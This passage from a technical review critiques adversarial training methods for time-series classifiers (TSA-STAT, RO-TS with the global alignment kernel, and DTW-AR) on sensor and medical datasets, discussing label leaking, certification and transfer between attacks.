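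Label leaking could explain why FGSM did worst. FGSM changes every reading by the same amount in a direction that depends on the label, which gives the network an obvious pattern to learn instead of the real signal. Learning this pattern would waste some of the network's capacity even if every altered signal kept its true class.

Capacity matters for the other attacks too. A small network may be unable to fit both the original and the altered signals, and may lose some accuracy on the originals. Belkhouja and Doppa report that larger FGSM and PGD perturbations made adversarial training considerably worse. But larger perturbations are both harder to fit and more likely to change the true class, so this result doesn't show whether limited capacity or changed classes were responsible. Using three architectures is a partial check on capacity, though each gain they report as a number comes from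 only one architecture.

The improvements might come from TSA-STAT examples serving as extra data, regardless of whether they are adversarial. A network with few training examples may benefit from almost any reasonable addition, and Belkhouja and colleagues note in their work on robust training that labelled time-series datasets tend to be smaller than those for images and text.

A more direct experiment would use the same architecture, number of extra windows and perturbation size for every network. The researcher would then remove the altered windows whose true class had changed and train again. If accuracy recovered, wrong labels were the cause; otherwise, she would have to consider the other explanations. For wearables, she could identify some of the mislabeled windows by comparing them with recordings of known activities, but borderline cases would remain.

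### More certified inputs

Belkhouja and Doppa also tested whether training enlarged the TSA-STAT certificate, which bounds the safe change in a signal's mean. On HAPT, training on TSA-STAT examples raised the share of certified inputs by 20% at a bound of 0 and by 10% at a bound of 1.

The first figure measures accuracy on noisy copies, with a noise standard deviation of about 0.32 per reading. The improvement is useful because real sensors are noisy, but it doesn't prove that the model can resist an attack.

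The second figure is harder to interpret because of the errors in the published method. Under the same noise, a larger bound usually still means a clearer majority. But a unanimous vote gets a bound of only 0.01, so a network whose vote improves from near-unanimous to unanimous can lose its certificate at 1. The 10% rise could therefore understate or overstate the improvement.

Belkhouja and Doppa ran the same test on networks trained with added Gaussian noise. TSA-STAT training gave the highest accuracy at a given bound on most datasets. This comparison best addresses the "any extra data" explanation, because both kinds of training add altered signals. It is weakened by their not stating how much Gaussian noise they used in training, since weak noise would do little to prepare a network for a test with a standard deviation of 0.32.

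### RO-TS and the global alignment kernel

Belkhouja and colleagues bring time-tolerant distances into min-max training with a method called RO-TS (RObust Training for Time-Series). DTW uses only the cheapest alignment between two series. RO-TS instead uses the global alignment kernel, which adds up a score for every alignment:

k(X, X′) = Σ_π exp( −d_π(X, X′)/ν ).

Here d_π is the total difference between the readings that alignment π matches, and ν sets how quickly the score falls as that total grows. The corresponding distance is −ν ln k. Unlike the DTW distance, it changes smoothly with the readings, so an attacker can always compute its gradient. It differs from the DTW distance by at most ν times the logarithm of the number of alignments, so it approaches that distance as ν shrinks.

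That number is enormous. Two series of 30 readings have more than 10²¹ alignments, so the two distances can differ by as much as 49ν. If ν is large, poor alignments contribute heavily to the sum, which can have odd effects. Take X = (0, 1, 0), with absolute differences and ν = 2. The 13 possible alignments give these results:

| Compared with X | k | Distance, −ν ln k |
|---|---|---|
| X itself, (0, 1, 0) | 6.37 | −3.70 |
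| A flat line, (0, 0, 0) | 6.55 | −3.76 |

By this measure, the flat line is closer to X than X is to itself, because it matches X worse on the best alignment but better on many of the poor ones. An attack that uses this distance as a penalty would therefore get a small reward for erasing the peak. Dividing k by the square root of k(X, X) · k(X′, X′) corrects this, giving 1 for identical series and 0.72 for the flat line, but the RO-TS objective doesn't include this step.

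With aᵢ as the perturbation of training series i, the objective is

min over w, max over a, of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(Xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ; w) + λ ln k(Xᵢ, Xᵢ + aᵢ) ].

The second term replaces a strict limit with a penalty, because ln k falls as the altered series moves away from the original. Computing k exactly takes time proportional to the square of the series length, so the algorithm estimates it as training proceeds. It stores one perturbation and one estimate of k for each series, with every perturbation starting at zero, and then repeats these steps:

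1. Draw 10 to 25 series, add their stored perturbations, and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss.
2. For each series drawn, sample some alignments at random and blend their total score into the stored estimate of k.
3. Move each of those perturbations one step in the direction that raises the objective, using the new weights.

The attack therefore continues from where it stopped the last time the algorithm drew that series. This saves time, but each perturbation gets few steps when the dataset is large. The experiments ran for at most 500 rounds, so with 500 training series, each perturbation would get about 25 steps at most.

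Belkhouja and colleagues say they sampled 15% of all alignments. Even for series of 30 readings, that would be more than 10²⁰ alignments, so the figure presumably refers to a smaller pool chosen in advance. Sampling also works poorly when ν is small, because a few alignments with small total distances then supply nearly all of k, and a random sample is likely to miss them.

If the gradient vanishes only at a global optimum for both the attacker and the network, the training error provably approaches its minimum at a known rate, and the estimate of k becomes accurate along the way. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, but in practice training settled within about 150 rounds on most of the datasets.

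The experiments used one convolutional network and nine UCR datasets, four of them with several channels. The researchers tested each trained network on FGSM examples, PGD examples and Gaussian noise. In most cases, RO-TS kept accuracy higher than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD did. It also did better on most datasets than stability training, which penalises a network when adding noise to its input changes its output. But stability training used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.04 and gave the penalty a weight of 0.01, so a stronger version might have narrowed the gap.

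The best test of the distance itself is a comparison of RO-TS training using its kernel with the same training using Euclidean distance. The kernel did much better on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about equally well on Synthetic Control and ArticularyWR, a dataset of speech movements. Because only the distance changes, this is better evidence for a time-tolerant distance than the comparison with FGSM or PGD training. But the experiments used a single value of λ, and the two distances have different scales. The same λ can therefore allow larger perturbations under one distance than under the other, and some of the gain may come from this difference in perturbation size.

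### DTW-AR and plain time warping

In Belkhouja and colleagues' DTW-AR experiments, every kind of training based on Euclidean distance lowered accuracy on clean data for at least one dataset, while DTW-AR training raised it for several.

They also trained networks on randomly warped signals, which are much cheaper to make. The table shows how many signals each network labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: clean | Warping: clean | Warping: warped | Warping: DTW-AR examples | DTW-AR training: clean | DTW-AR training: warped | DTW-AR training: DTW-AR examples |
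|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 42% | 29% | 42% | 38% | 82% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 90% | 90% | 26% | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| ERing | 94% | 90% | 89% | 43% | 96% | 90% | 99% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 70% | 68% | 20% | 75% | 72% | 96% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 83% | 52% | 86% | 80% | 92% |

DTW-AR training beat ordinary training by an average of 2.4 percentage points on clean data, while plain warping did 1.4 points worse. This supports the claim that DTW-AR examples do more than add variety, although the gains are modest.

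The last column can't measure resistance to attack in the usual sense, although its results look much more impressive. An attacker can leave a signal unchanged, so a network's accuracy under a full attack can't be higher than its accuracy on the same signals before the attack. Yet on four of the five datasets, the DTW-AR-trained network did better on altered signals than on clean ones. On Heartbeat, it mislabelled a quarter of the clean recordings but only 4% of the altered ones.

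Label leaking would explain this. The examples appear to come from attacks on the original network, and the retrained network may have learned to detect traces of those attacks. On AtrialFibrillation, where it could barely classify the clean signals, those traces may have been more informative than the heart rhythm. Belkhouja and colleagues' use of test examples that had fooled the original network probably explains little of the difference, because DTW-AR had succeeded on every signal in the white-box setting. The natural next test is to run DTW-AR again on the retrained network.

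DTW-AR training also did not make the networks especially tolerant of ordinary warping. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points when the signals were randomly warped, while networks trained on random warping lost at most 3. Average accuracy on warped signals was about 75% for both methods. A developer concerned about people moving at different speeds would gain about as much from training on random warping, which takes less computation, though DTW-AR training might still be worthwhile for its accuracy on unwarped data.

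### Noise, scaling and new people

Plain augmentation applies variations the developer expects, such as sensor noise, more vigorous movement or a change of pace, whereas an attack looks for changes that make the classifier fail. Random noise alters the signal in many directions, but rarely in one that causes an error. Scaling and time warping need care with worn sensors because they can break the physical relationships between channels.

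These changes have an important advantage over attacks because the developer can choose ones for which the label is known. If she rotates readings from a walk as though the phone were upside down, the correct label is still "walking". The rotation may also change the readings far more than a small norm limit allows, so training on norm-limited examples would not cover it.

In a chapter on wearable activity monitoring, Belkhouja's dissertation describes StatOpt, a method that generates training data for a classifier that must cope with sensor disturbances, including a device turned by 180 degrees. The chapter compares StatOpt with ordinary data augmentation.

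New wearers are a harder case because they differ from the training group in many ways at once. Adversarial examples are made by slightly altering recordings of people already in the data, so they may stay too close to those people's movements to help. The TSA-STAT, DTW-AR and RO-TS experiments used each dataset's standard splits and don't report accuracy separately for people not in the training data. It is therefore unclear whether these methods would reduce the drop of about 15 points that Burzer and colleagues found for new people.

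The experiment by Saeb and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because training on some volunteers' faked movements helped a classifier with other people's faked movements. But the training examples involved the same kind of deception as the test, so the result doesn't show that a classifier would do better with an unusual gait that isn't faked.

### Protection against other attacks

In theory, what a network learns from one constraint carries over to another if the first allows every signal that the second does. With squared differences, the DTW set contains the Euclidean set with the same limit, so a network that gave the right label throughout the DTW set would also do so throughout the Euclidean set, but the reverse doesn't follow.

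The published results show a similar imbalance. Training LSTM and transformer networks on PGD examples lowered DTW-AR's average success rate against them only from 86% to 78%, and Belkhouja and colleagues got 77% with FGSM examples. Networks trained on DTW-AR examples, however, resisted FGSM and PGD examples on almost every dataset. They also resisted attacks limited by other norms and a Carlini-Wagner attack that used soft-DTW. Training on examples from the soft-DTW attack did not stop DTW-AR.

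The protection gained from training on DTW-AR examples depended on α₂, the weight of a term that pushes examples away from the original in Euclidean distance. With α₂ = 0, the trained network resisted the older attacks about as well as before but failed against some DTW-AR examples. Using only values above 0 gave the worst results, because the training data then lacked examples close to the originals. Varying α₂ between 0 and 1, which included both near and distant examples, gave the best protection. A wider constraint is therefore not enough if the training examples cover only part of what it allows.

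TSA-STAT has been compared with fewer alternatives. Belkhouja and Doppa found that training on its examples protected networks against the generator-based attack of Karim, Majumdar and Darabi, while training on the generator's examples did not protect them against TSA-STAT. The generator often fails to find an example, so it supplied less varied training data. Limits on statistics allow some signals that limits on norms forbid, and vice versa, so training on examples made under one kind of limit does not guarantee protection against examples made under the other.

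Most of these tests appear to reuse examples made for an earlier network, so they measure how well those examples transfer to the retrained one. To find out whether training has removed a weakness or replaced it with another, a tester would have to attack the retrained network directly, under both the constraint used in training and the new one. She could then compare the network's accuracy on the same signals before and after the attack, using recordings from people whose data were not used to develop the network or the attack.
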